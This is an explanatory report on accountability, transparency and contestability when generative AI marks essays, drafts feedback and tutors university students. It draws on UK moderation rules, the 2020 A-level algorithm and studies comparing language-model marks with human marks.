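# Accountability and transparency when generative AI marks, gives feedback and tutors in higher education

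## How marks, feedback and tutoring decisions are made

Universities assess students to certify what they have achieved and to help them achieve more. Lecturers read and mark essays, lab reports and exam scripts, write comments, and answer questions from students who are stuck. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to written instructions, can now do a version of all these tasks. The kind relevant to marking is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI marking means using such a model to propose or set a mark, whether or not a person checks it.

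Universities have long used software to deduct marks for late work, score multiple-choice tests and calculate degree averages. But a person decided how good an essay was, and universities based their checks, appeals and idea of who is accountable for a mark on that arrangement.

### One essay, from rubric to exam board

Suppose a second-year history student hands in an essay on the causes of the English Civil War. The module has 120 students and carries 20 credits, and the essay counts for half of the module mark. The students were given a rubric, which lists the marking criteria (argument, use of evidence, structure, referencing) and describes work at each level. Procedures differ somewhat between British universities. This example follows the University of Westminster's because its *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026) gives numbers for each step.

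A first marker, who need not have taught the module, reads the essay against the criteria and awards a mark. Under the *Marking and Internal Moderation Practice Guidance for Edinburgh Napier 2025/26*, both the mark and the comments are provisional at this stage. If the mark is 64, for example, it falls in the upper-second band (60 to 69).

The next step is moderation, which checks the marking more than any one essay. For a module of this size, the moderator looks at at least 15 per cent of the work, or 18 essays, drawn from every marker and the whole range of marks. The sample must include every essay that fell one or two marks short of a pass. The moderator sees the original mark and feedback and decides whether the mark is appropriate, but cannot change it. If the moderator has doubts, another marker reviews the sample. If that marker shares the doubts, every essay the original marker marked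 for the assignment must be marked again. The module leader also checks all 120 students' marks for inconsistencies between markers and unexplained outliers.

Similarly, under the University of Bristol's *16. Marking and moderation*, a moderator may prompt an adjustment to a whole set of marks or to an identified part of it, but never to a single mark in isolation. Bristol uses double-blind marking, in which two people mark independently and then agree a result, mainly for dissertations and other special cases. For large modules, it recommends that all the markers first mark the same few scripts and settle how to apply the criteria.

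An external examiner, an academic from outside the university, then sees between 10 and 25 per cent of the work, here 12 to 30 essays. The examiner checks that standards are comparable with those elsewhere and that the marking was consistent and followed the rules. At Westminster the examiner may recommend raising or lowering all the marks by a set amount, or re-marking the whole group's work, but should not settle disagreements between two markers. External examining is almost 200 years old and rests largely on custom. UKSCQA, a UK-wide standing committee on quality, issued its *External Examining Principles* in 2022, but they are voluntary, and the English regulator does not require external examining. Wonkhe's *What external examiners do and why it matters* describes confusion over whether examiners are there to audit the process, judge standards or help improve the course.

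The exam board meets last. At the University of Westminster, boards are responsible for ratifying marks, confirming who progresses and what class of degree students receive, and checking that markers and moderators followed the procedure and that the spread of marks looks right. They work with results and records rather than the essays themselves.

With the minimum samples, only the first marker reads about 90 of the 120 essays, even if the moderator's and the external examiner's samples have no essays in common. For those 90, the first mark is in effect the final one. If a university replaces the first marker with a language model and leaves the other four steps as they are, nobody will read those essays before their marks become final.

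### A mark that follows from a rule

Now suppose the essay arrived two days late, at a university that deducts five marks per day. Its mark falls from an upper second to a lower second: 64 − (5 × 2) = 54. To make this deduction, software needs only the deadline, the submission time and a record of any extension, and the student can check it with the same three facts.

The rule is invented but close to real ones. In the University of Nottingham's *Assessed coursework regulations*, a mark of 67 becomes 62 and then 57 as working days pass. The University of Westminster deducts a flat ten marks, so that 70 becomes 60, but does not reduce a mark below the pass mark. Drafting these rules takes care. The University of Bristol's *24. Penalties* defines a "day" as 24 hours from the deadline, excluding public holidays and closure days. Nottingham's regulation sets a reduction of "5%", which could mean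 5 per cent of the student's mark (3.35 marks off a 67), but the University of Nottingham's *Essential information* makes clear that it means five percentage points. People must also weigh evidence when a student who was ill asks for special consideration. Once they have settled such matters, making the deduction requires no judgement.

The 64 is a different sort of decision. The University of Westminster states, "Assessment is a matter of academic judgement, not simply computation of marks." The mark is a pedagogical judgment, meaning an assessment of the quality of a student's work or understanding, or of what would help the student learn, that no stated rule fully settles.

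### Marking, feedback and tutoring

Marking, feedback and tutoring affect students differently, though lecturers often do all three in the same week, sometimes on the same piece of work. Marking (called grading in the US) changes the student's record. The University of Minnesota's guidance on generative AI explains that points on an assignment count towards the course grade, which counts towards the grade average, which can affect scholarships, admission to further study and a student's standing on the programme. Feedback changes what the student does next, either by helping them revise a draft or, when it comes at the end, by advising them on later work.

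Summative assessment counts towards a result, while formative assessment serves only to help the student improve. One assignment can include both. The history student's 64 is summative, but a comment that the essay relies too heavily on a single historian is formative, because it can only help with the next essay.

Tutoring happens while a student is still working. When someone stuck on a mechanics problem asks for help, the tutor has to choose whether to give the answer, offer a hint or ask a question, then choose again after the student replies. A tutor may make dozens of these choices in an hour, and normally none of them is recorded. Hall (2026), in *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, a report for *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that a software vendor paid for, describes several ways teachers have used AI in such work. For a physics class at Harvard, the developers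 of an AI tutor put complete step-by-step solutions into its instructions so that it would not make mistakes working them out itself. Jason Gulya, who teaches English at Berkeley College, made a "pressure bot" that questions students about a text and presses them for evidence. The students hand in the transcript, so Gulya can see where the bot took over the conversation. At the University of California, Davis, students get comments on a draft from classmates and from AI, and reflect on both before they revise.

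Mistakes in marking, feedback and tutoring harm students in different ways. A mark that is too low can lower the student's degree class. A bad comment can lead the student to rewrite a paragraph that was fine. A bad hint may leave a misunderstanding that nobody notices until the exam, if at all.

### How a language model produces a mark and a comment

A lecturer who wants a model to mark a history essay gives it a prompt containing an instruction (such as "mark this essay out of 100 and write 150 words of feedback"), the rubric, the essay and perhaps a few essays that people have already marked. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. From these numbers, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. This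 process produces both the mark and the feedback, one token at a time.

The calculation uses a very large number of parameters, often billions. These are numbers that an algorithm adjusted during training on vast quantities of text, until the model became good at predicting what comes next. Developers then trained it further to follow instructions. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England, points out that a mark scheme in a prompt does not become part of the model. Like the essay, it is text for the model to continue from.

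In an invented example, the text so far ends with the word "Mark", and the model gives 62 a probability of 30 per cent, 64 a probability of 25 per cent and 58 a probability of 10 per cent. Software that always picks the most likely token will print 62. Chat products commonly pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a second run on the same essay may print 64 or 58. According to Williamson, outputs have varied even under settings meant to prevent it. The 30 per cent is the probability that "62" comes next in this text, and is little guide to whether 62 is the right mark.

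The order in which the lecturer asks for the mark and the comment also matters, because the model writes the second as a continuation of text that already includes the first. Many current models write some intermediate working before they give either.

Automated marking is much older than generative AI. For multiple choice, a machine compares each answer with a key, and the same method works for one-word answers. In Williamson's example, the answer is "oxygen", and the examiner has to decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol. For feature-based essay scoring, developers choose things to measure in an essay, such as length or complexity of vocabulary, and fit a formula that predicts the marks people gave to a training set. Automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate study, and in TOEFL, a test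 of English. A trained neural scorer forms its own features, and some versions start from an existing language model. All the trained systems need to learn from answers that people have marked, but a general-purpose chatbot needs only a prompt. It is therefore the only form of automated essay marking that a lecturer can set up alone in an afternoon for a new question.

### How many lecturers use it

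Teaching staff now use AI widely, but far fewer say they mark with it. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) covered more than 18,000 teaching staff in 35 countries. It found that 77 per cent had used AI in their teaching, up from 61 per cent a year before. In the United States and Canada, 54 per cent had done so. Generating feedback on student work was among the seven most common uses.

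The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada asked its staff about marking and feedback separately in February and March 2026. Of the 489 who answered, 41 per cent did not use generative AI for teaching. Among the 288 who did, 59 per cent used it to create course materials, 18 per cent to draft feedback and 7 per cent to assess student work. About one in ten of all respondents therefore used it for feedback and one in 25 for marking.

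Hall reports a higher number from a late 2025 survey of 1,057 academics in the United States, of whom 11 per cent used AI to mark at some level. Elon University, one of the two bodies that ran the survey, calls it non-scientific in its announcement, *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026). The sample also leans towards small classes. According to Imagining the Digital Future (2026), Elon's research centre, 88 per cent of respondents most often taught groups of 40 or fewer, and only 2 per cent taught more than 100. The survey therefore included almost nobody with several hundred essays to mark, the people who would save the most time by using AI.

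Usage logs do not depend on what people will admit to, but they have other limits. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 that it could link to university teaching or administration. *How educators use Claude* reports that 7 per cent of these conversations concerned assessing students' performance. This figure does not show what share of lecturers used Claude for assessment, and the company's filter caught only about 1.5 per cent of the conversations from university email addresses. In the category that covers evaluating students and keeping their records, people handed over the whole task in 48.9 per cent of cases, one of the highest rates for any kind of work in the study. Anthropic could not tell how much of the output reached students as marks or feedback.

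*Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (Jisc, 2025), from the agency that supports digital technology in British colleges and universities, describes staff who use AI to mark right-or-wrong answers, draft feedback and check that comments match the criteria. Some were trying it on whole assignments. AI use is much more common among students. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94 per cent of full-time UK undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work.

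The survey figures for staff are probably too low. Research Whisperer's *Academic (mis)uses of GenAI* (2026) reports on an anonymous survey about uses that colleagues might frown on, and drafting student feedback came up among the more than 200 responses. One academic described feeling guilty and wondering about "going to get caught". The respondents were self-selected, so the survey cannot show how common the practice is, but it gives a reason to doubt that everyone admits to it when an employer asks.

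Vendors are also adding AI to learning management systems, the websites through which students hand in work and collect their marks. A lecturer with such a system no longer has to paste an essay into a chatbot, and Hall expects the numbers to rise for that reason. *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education* (Flores, Cline and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from California State University Channel Islands, lists rubric writing, feedback drafting and automated scoring among the things these tools can do, and notes that most institutions have no formal policy on staff using AI to mark. A few people have already gone much further. At New York University, Panagiotis Ipeirotis had an AI voice agent give 36 students an oral final exam. He then had three language models mark the transcripts, which he and a teaching assistant also marked.

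### What it takes to question a mark

People often use five common terms in this debate as if they meant the same thing. Responsibility is the duty to do one's own task properly, such as a first marker's duty to mark an essay. Accountability is an identified party's duty to explain and defend a decision to others, and to bear consequences if it was wrong. Transparency means giving the people concerned appropriate information on whether, how and for what AI is used. An explanation tells the recipient why a decision came out as it did, in terms they can follow. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision before someone able to change it. The UK government's principles for regulating AI, which Williamson sets out, group transparency with explainability and list accountability and contestability as separate items.

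Disclosure, explanation, appeal and responsibility depend on one another in practice. Suppose a model proposed a mark of 64 and the lecturer released it. A student who does not know that a model was involved has no reason to ask what was in the prompt, or whether anyone read the essay. A student who knows, but gets no explanation, can object only to the number. Given an explanation, such as a comment that the essay omits taxation, the student can point to the two pages that cover it. The objection still has to reach someone with the authority to change the mark and a duty to reply, and it is hard to identify that person unless the university decided beforehand who was responsible for the marking.

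A lecturer can answer for a mark of 64 without knowing how the model arrived at it, by rereading the essay and defending the mark from the rubric. Disclosure does very little by itself, because a student may know which model marked the essay, and with what prompt, and still have nobody to complain to.

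## How judging student work differs from applying a rule

The history student whose essay was two days late can recompute the ten-mark deduction alone. If the deduction is wrong, someone has recorded a fact incorrectly, misapplied the rule or overlooked an exception, and the student can say which.

The mark of 64 cannot be checked by recalculating it. If part of it rests on a criterion such as "critical engagement with the literature", two lecturers can read the same essay against the same rubric, and one may see engagement where the other sees summary, without either getting a fact wrong. Checking the mark therefore requires a competent person to read the essay and form their own judgment. A marker explaining the mark has to justify it with reasons drawn from the criteria and the work. A student who wants to challenge it has to persuade someone with authority to look again.

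This argument separates two kinds of decision, and it would hold whether people or software made both. It rests on two claims that may be false. One is that no rubric, however detailed, would let someone recompute the mark. The other is that decisions made by stated rules are as easy to check as the late penalty.

### Rules and standards in law

Legal theorists call this the difference between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) uses the common example of driving. A ban on exceeding 55 miles per hour is a rule, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, so the court must also decide what was excessive on that road on that day. For Kaplow the difference is mainly one of timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts and courts give a standard its content afterwards. Rules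 take more work to draw up and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the effort when the same situation keeps recurring, as it does with late essays but not with originality, which takes a different form each time.

The line between applying a rule and judging student work is blurred. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Even a late penalty has doubtful cases, which is why the University of Bristol has to define a "day". Marking criteria also have some clear cases. An essay that cites nobody has not engaged with the literature, and a lecturer who gave it high marks for doing so would be wrong. Most essays are less clear-cut, and the wording of the criterion does not settle how well they meet it.

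### Why adding criteria does not settle the mark

Markers can try to turn a standard of quality into rules by splitting it into criteria, scoring each one and adding up the scores. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that for essays, designs and other tasks with no single right answer, this procedure will give some works a grade that misrepresents their quality, however carefully the marker follows it.

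Every rubric is a selection from the possible criteria. Lists of criteria for written work commonly have 6 to 12 entries, but Sadler gathered more than 50 from published lists and did not think the collection complete. Any usable rubric therefore leaves most of them out, and some essays will be good or bad in ways it doesn't cover. Criteria also overlap. A marker who has already scored argument and structure may find nothing left to assess under "coherence". Experienced markers also recognise some qualities that they cannot put into words.

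Adding up the scores causes further problems. A high score on one criterion offsets a low score on another, but good referencing should not make up for answering the wrong question. A sum also ignores how criteria combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, any of which may affect an essay's quality.

Markers notice when the criterion scores don't match their overall judgement. Sadler describes work that seems brilliant overall but does not excel on every criterion, and work that scores well throughout but is mediocre. Markers commonly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the mark they think the work deserves. The student then receives a completed grid that looks like the source of the mark, although the marker filled it in to fit. Sadler calls this a "veil of rigour" and thinks it makes marks harder for students to question.

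Sadler's evidence for these habits came from conversations with academics, and there is no count of how often they occur. The structural argument holds without one, since a single outstanding essay with a middling total is enough to show that the overall judgment and the total can differ. But it is convincing only if the reader trusts the overall judgment more than the total, and Sadler acknowledges that marking by overall impression has weaknesses. Markers grow more lenient or severe as they go, and the previous essay or their knowledge of the student can sway them. The argument therefore shows that criteria are insufficient but gives no reason to think impressions are reliable.

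Rubrics may still be worth having because they can help students see what to aim for, even if they cannot determine the mark. Jönsson and Prins note research in which explicit criteria improved students' performance and reduced their anxiety.

### Stated, repeatable, inspectable

Calling a process "rule-based" tends to suggest that someone has stated the rule, that the same input always gives the same output, and that people can inspect how the output came about. The late penalty has all three properties, so it is easy to treat them as a single property.

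Islam, a computer science lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *AI for Marking* that marking must be repeatable, so that two students who give the same answer get the same mark. Quiz engines and automatic tests of program code meet this requirement, but language models do not, because their output varies between runs and providers change the models over time. This is a serious defect in a marking system, but fixing it would not turn marking into rule-following. If a university stored the first mark a model gave each essay and returned it whenever anyone asked, the marks would be perfectly repeatable but no better justified than before.

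Other processes can also have some of these properties without the others. If a department allocates places on a full module by lottery, the rule is public and anyone can watch the draw, but a second draw will give a different result. A software company can keep a very simple formula secret. A table that Williamson drew up for Ofqual in January 2026 shows that automated marking systems also combine these properties in different ways. Three of its rows are shown here as columns.

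| Type of system | Can experts trace how it produces a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Could it learn bias from human marking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine trained on marked answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with further training on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| General-purpose language model given a prompt | No | Not necessarily | No |

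The neural network is the telling case. It will give an answer the same mark every time, but even its designers cannot follow how its parameters combine to produce that mark. Whether the mark depends on anything the exam is supposed to assess is something they have to investigate separately. (The "No" at the bottom right is less comforting than it looks, because a general-purpose model can pick up bias from the rest of its training data.)

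Tracing a mark to its causes also has a limit, because those causes may not justify the mark. Developers of a feature-based engine may include the length of an answer because that brings the engine's marks closer to those of human markers, even though the exam is not meant to reward length. An expert could then explain exactly why an essay got its mark, but part of the explanation would be that the essay was long.

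### Quizzes and very detailed rubrics

Software marking a quiz assesses understanding by applying a rule, but setting up that rule takes judgment. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* exempts computer-marked quizzes because staff have already used their academic judgment in setting up the marking. Williamson likewise says that the expertise goes into writing the question and the answer key, after which any person or machine that can read the student's choice can mark it.

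Marking multiple-choice questions by software still depends on judgment, but someone exercises it earlier, when writing the answer key. A student who believes that option C was also correct is disputing the key, since the software compared the answer with it as it should. A lecturer has to settle the dispute and, if the student is right, can correct the key and re-mark everyone.

Essays are hard to mark by a fixed rule because nobody can foresee what students will write. Williamson cites research by Suto and Greatorex, which found that examiners simply match some answers to the mark scheme but have to evaluate what others mean. Even on the same question, an examiner may be able to match a strong, conventional answer but have to think hard about a long or unexpected one.

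Suppose a lecturer tries to foresee as much as possible and replaces the criterion "critical engagement" with 40 yes-or-no items, such as "identifies two historians who disagree" and "gives a reason for preferring one account". A language model answers each item and ordinary software adds up the results. This is an improvement for the student, who can recompute the total and, if the model answered "no" to item 17, point to the paragraph that should have earned a "yes".

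But it does not make the mark recomputable. Whether a sentence on page three counts as "a reason" is still open to interpretation, and including the item in the prompt does not determine how the model will respond to it. 3:16 AM's *On the Fruitful Fusion of Williamson's, Sorensen's and Fine's Theories of Vagueness* (the Williamson in the title is a philosopher) makes a philosophical version of this point, that finer criteria can reduce ambiguity and noise but cannot remove a vague term's borderline cases. By Sadler's test, a set of criteria is sufficient only if no work can be strong on every criterion and still not be very good. A dull essay that met all 40 criteria would show that the set was insufficient.

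For some tasks, marking does amount to applying a rule. Sadler's argument excludes work whose quality consists entirely in measurable performance, such as a solution judged only on whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. Some programming exercises fit this description. How far a detailed rubric can turn marking into rule-following therefore depends on the task, and a history essay is among the tasks where it can do so least.

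### England's 2020 A-level algorithm

Events in August 2020 severely tested the other claim, that decisions made by stated rules are easy to check and explain. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and which decide many university places. Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a rank order of the students in that subject. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the schools' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Exam boards therefore adjusted these grades with a statistical model.

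Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation with a worked example. It starts from the school's own record in the subject. Over three years, 19.1 per cent of the example school's students had achieved an A or better. The next step compares the earlier results of this year's students, mostly from exams at 16, with those of their predecessors. On national patterns, 22.5 per cent of this year's group would get at least an A, against 18.8 per cent of the earlier groups. The model adds that difference to the school's record, scaled by the share of students whose earlier results are available, here 0.89:

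19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8) = 22.4 per cent

Applying the same calculation to every grade boundary produced a predicted spread of grades for the school. The teachers' rank order then determined which students received which grades.

This was a fully rule-based system. Ofqual published the formula, the same data would always give the same grades, and Ofqual chose this model over others partly because it was easier to explain to schools. But the formula used students' earlier exam results only to predict the spread of grades for the whole group, never to set an individual's grade. A student could miss an A because earlier students at the school had rarely got one, and checking the arithmetic would only confirm that this had happened. The teachers' rank order was the only input that drew on knowledge of the individual, and it was a pedagogical judgment that nobody could recompute.

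The model lowered about 39 per cent of 718,276 A-level grades from what the school had submitted and raised 2.2 per cent. It lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. The decision to award the schools' grades instead came on 17 August, four days after results day, as Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records. Students whose calculated grade was higher kept it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

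Accounts of why it failed differ in emphasis. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review* blames "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) covered all four UK nations, each of which used a model and then abandoned it. The report found that regulators had not published their full methods in advance and had done little human review of individual results before releasing them, relying on appeals to catch problems. It identified the perception that poorer students had lost out as a key cause of the anger, although the regulators' own analyses found that gaps between groups had not widened. Those analyses compared groups, so they could not explain why any one student deserved a B.

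A rule can be public, repeatable and easy to follow and still give the wrong kind of reason for a mark. Lateness is a good explanation for a late penalty because the penalty is for lateness. But an A level is supposed to certify what a student knows and can do, so a school's past results are not a good explanation for a student's grade.

### Judgments hidden in rules, and markers who cannot explain themselves

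A fair objection to this contrast is that rule-based systems also contain judgments, hidden in technical choices. Ofqual's 2020 model contained many such judgments. Statistics are unreliable for small classes, so the model gave more weight to teachers' grades where the average size of a school's current and past entries in a subject fell below 15, and it used only those grades for the smallest classes. Ofqual had to choose a cut-off that balanced weak statistics against generous teacher grades and the wish to treat most students alike. The choice had large effects. In Latin, where classes are small, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

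This shows that rules are not neutral, but they still differ from marking by judgment. Once Ofqual had published the number 15, anyone could find it, see whom it helped and argue for a different one. A lecturer's working sense of what counts as critical engagement is not written down in any document, nor is whatever plays the same role in a language model, and either may shift from one essay to the next. Rules have this advantage only once they are published, however, and in 2020 Ofqual released the full details on the same day as the grades came out.

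Another objection is that human markers are opaque too. Williamson accepts that people cannot give complete and faithful accounts of how they reach decisions, which psychologists have known since the 1970s. Markers also disagree with one another, and Sadler's markers filled in their grids to fit their overall judgements. Yet a classification by Casabianca and colleagues, which Williamson reproduces, ranks human marking as the most transparent method. This ranking is hard to accept if transparency means knowing what produced the mark, but it makes more sense if transparency means having somebody to ask about it.

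Wheeler (2025), in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, defends human marking on roughly that basis. Wheeler, a learning technologist at the University of Manchester, grants that human marking can be biased and inconsistent, but argues that markers can answer for it through dialogue, revision and professional reflection. They can, but a marker with 120 essays and a deadline may do very little of this. A chatbot will also discuss its mark and offer to revise it, though what it writes may have little to do with how it arrived at the mark.

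When a stated rule is the accepted basis for a decision, recomputing the result is enough to check it, and citing the rule and the facts is enough to explain it. When the basis is the quality of the work, somebody has to read the work and give reasons, whether a person, a formula or a language model produced the mark. The university already has such a reader when a person does the marking, but with AI marking it has to assign one.

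### Does a language model judge, or only calculate?

Williamson recommends reserving "judgement" for deliberation and using "reckoning" for processes that resemble calculation. On this view, academic judgment is one person's thinking about the product of another's thinking, and no current AI system exercises it. A system can apply rules that someone has derived from human judgments, or produce marks close to those of human judges, but neither amounts to judging. Williamson quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2024 that a bare language model is "not in the business of making judgements", since it only models which words are likely to follow others.

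Some experiments support this view. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could give good directions around New York without having formed a valid map of its streets, and its performance dropped sharply when they introduced detours. Other studies found that replacing a word with a synonym could change a model's performance, but a synonym should not change the judgement of a marker who understood an essay.

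On the opposing view, whether a system judges depends on what it does, not what it is made of. A model judges if it can tell a strong essay from a weak one on an unfamiliar topic, give relevant reasons, and change its assessment when someone points out a passage it missed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the best-known defence of the general idea, Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. According to Williamson's own paper, some psychologists think even a human marker's careful scrutiny consists of rapid, automatic judgments, of which the marker reports only the combined result. If they are right, deliberation may not separate people from models as clearly as the definition requires. Shanahan's remark, too, was about the bare model, and a product that plans, consults documents and checks its work is more than that.

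The experimental evidence is also dated. Much of what Williamson cites is from 2024 or earlier, the paper's usual example of a generative model is GPT-4, and the newest model when Williamson wrote was GPT-5. Models have become far more capable since. An older model's weakness with synonyms or detours is a reason to test a current model, but it does not show how a current model will handle an essay.

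Improvements in AI are less likely to weaken the conceptual part of the argument. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is built around the same pair of terms, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that judgment requires ethical commitment and responsibility for getting the world right, as well as skill. More accurate marking would not by itself show that a model had that commitment or responsibility. Someone who agrees with Dennett will reply that we can observe commitment in a human marker only through what the marker says and does. A university can leave that dispute open and still insist that a person read the essay, because the student needs someone who can be held accountable.

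## When an AI mark counts as wrong

Suppose a model proposes a mark of 64 for the history essay, and a lecturer who has not seen that mark would have given it 68. Neither mark is necessarily wrong, because competent markers can differ on points the rubric does not settle.

Some errors are still clear. The model may criticise an essay for omitting something the essay covers. It may also give a mark that no competent marker would defend, such as 45 for an essay that several lecturers have independently put in the high 60s. A model can also be wrong across a whole module without being clearly wrong about any one essay. If it marks all 120 essays three marks too low, each mark may look defensible. A student who sees only their own mark cannot notice the pattern, and an appeal about one essay is unlikely to reveal it.

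### Agreement, reliability, bias and validity

Agreement is how closely two sets of marks match. The simplest measures are the share of essays that get the same degree class from both markers and the average gap between their marks. A rank correlation compares how the two markers rank the essays. It is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers also use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

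Reliability is whether the same essay gets the same mark again, from the same marker or another. Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction, such as marking everything too low or marking strong essays too low. Validity is whether the marks reflect what the assessment is supposed to assess. Marks can be perfectly reliable without being valid, as they would be if a marker gave every essay 62.

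Williamson notes that both researchers and industry guidance regard agreement with human marks as insufficient evidence of validity. A system can reach the human mark for the wrong reason, as the scoring engines that reward length do. If the human marks are unfair, a system that matches them is unfair too. Two sets of marks can also be similar overall but differ for individual students. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, imagine five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gave them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 would match the correct average and spread but reverse the ranking.

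Their experiment at Durham University produced a milder version of this. Five models marked 55 scripts, each made up of five short physics essays on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Without guidance, the models averaged 52, while five experienced human markers averaged 66. The researchers then added five complete scripts to the prompt, ranging from weak to strong, with their human marks. The models' average rose to 64, and the gap between their combined mark and the human average fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. The rank correlation with the human average was 0.09 without the examples and 0.03 with them. The examples showed the models where marks usually fall but did not help them tell better scripts from worse ones.

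The human markers barely agreed with one another on how to rank the essays (their average correlation was 0.05), so the experiment cannot show that the models ranked them badly. It does show that the average gap between AI and human marks can be small even when they don't agree at all about which essays are best. The models agreed with human markers much more closely on tasks that defined a good answer more tightly. Rank correlations were between 0.6 and 0.7 on university exam questions (answered by older AI models, not students) and above 0.8 on scientific plots.

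### How far human markers disagree

Human markers usually agree more than the Durham markers did. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier figures for British universities. Correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory psychology units. When two people marked the same exam answers without seeing each other's marks, the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.72.

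To see what a correlation means in marks, suppose two markers correlate at 0.6 and each one's marks have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 8. The difference between their marks then has a standard deviation of 8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) = 7.2, so they differ by nearly six marks on average. The Durham markers differed by slightly more, 6.8 marks on average. Because the upper-second band is only ten marks wide, two such markers will often disagree about the class.

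It is unreasonable to expect a model to match one marker more closely than a second marker would. But disagreement between human markers is a weak defence of a bad model, because a harsh model affects every module that uses it, not just the essays one lecturer marks. People also seem to hold AI to a stricter standard. In focus groups for OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led research project, participants tolerated and sometimes welcomed variation between human markers but were less willing to accept it from AI.

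Researchers at the University of Passau in Germany tried to compare human examiners with AI without assuming that the examiners were right. They measured how far the examiners agreed with one another on 300 written answers to six macroeconomics questions, then replaced one examiner with GPT-4 and measured again (Haimerl, 2025, *Passau study shows*). They took a rise in agreement as a sign that GPT-4 had done better than the person it replaced. In ranking answers, GPT-4 did about as well as the examiners and slightly raised agreement on some questions. It did slightly worse at awarding points, and was sometimes almost a full grade too generous by the examiners' standards.

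The method depends on the idea that markers who agree are closer to the truth. That is reasonable if their mistakes are unrelated. But if they all overrate fluent answers, a model that does the same will raise agreement and look like an improvement.

### The Cambridge-led study of 761 psychology essays

OpRaise tested AI marking on real coursework and exam essays. It published its main findings in May 2026, and Corsi and colleagues published the full analysis in October. For the study, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays that their universities had already marked and moderated: 133 from Cambridge, 172 from Nottingham and 456 from Manchester Metropolitan. In March 2026, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays.

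They first tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of grades, and whether they asked the model to give a mark directly, mark criterion by criterion, or choose a degree class first. Each model then marked the other 608 essays using its best-performing prompt. Individual models and combinations of them matched the human degree class for about 35 to 65 per cent of essays, depending mostly on the university. The table gives the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

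| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average gap from the human mark | 5.2 marks | 5.2 marks | 8.3 marks |
| Rank correlation with human marks | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

At Cambridge, the models' rankings of essays agreed with the human marks about as closely as human markers agree with one another. At the other two universities, the models' rank correlations were at or below the bottom of the range for human markers.

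In the October analysis, differences in the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge, although *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the May report, attributes the difference to the range of grades at each university. Even among essays that human markers had given marks in the 60s, the models were 5.4 marks out at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or local marking habits, and the study could not separate these. A university therefore learns little about its own essays from a good result at another university.

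**All three models bunched their marks towards the middle.** When the human marks for two essays differed by ten, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The models marked essays 11.6 too high when people had failed them or given them a third, and 11.9 too low when people had given them a first. They were most accurate for essays with human marks of 60 to 64. Neither telling the models to avoid bunching nor giving them the full rubric made any of them more accurate, and the rubric made Gemini considerably less accurate. Stretching the marks out again with a formula restored the spread but increased the average error, because it magnified the models' mistakes along with the real differences between essays.

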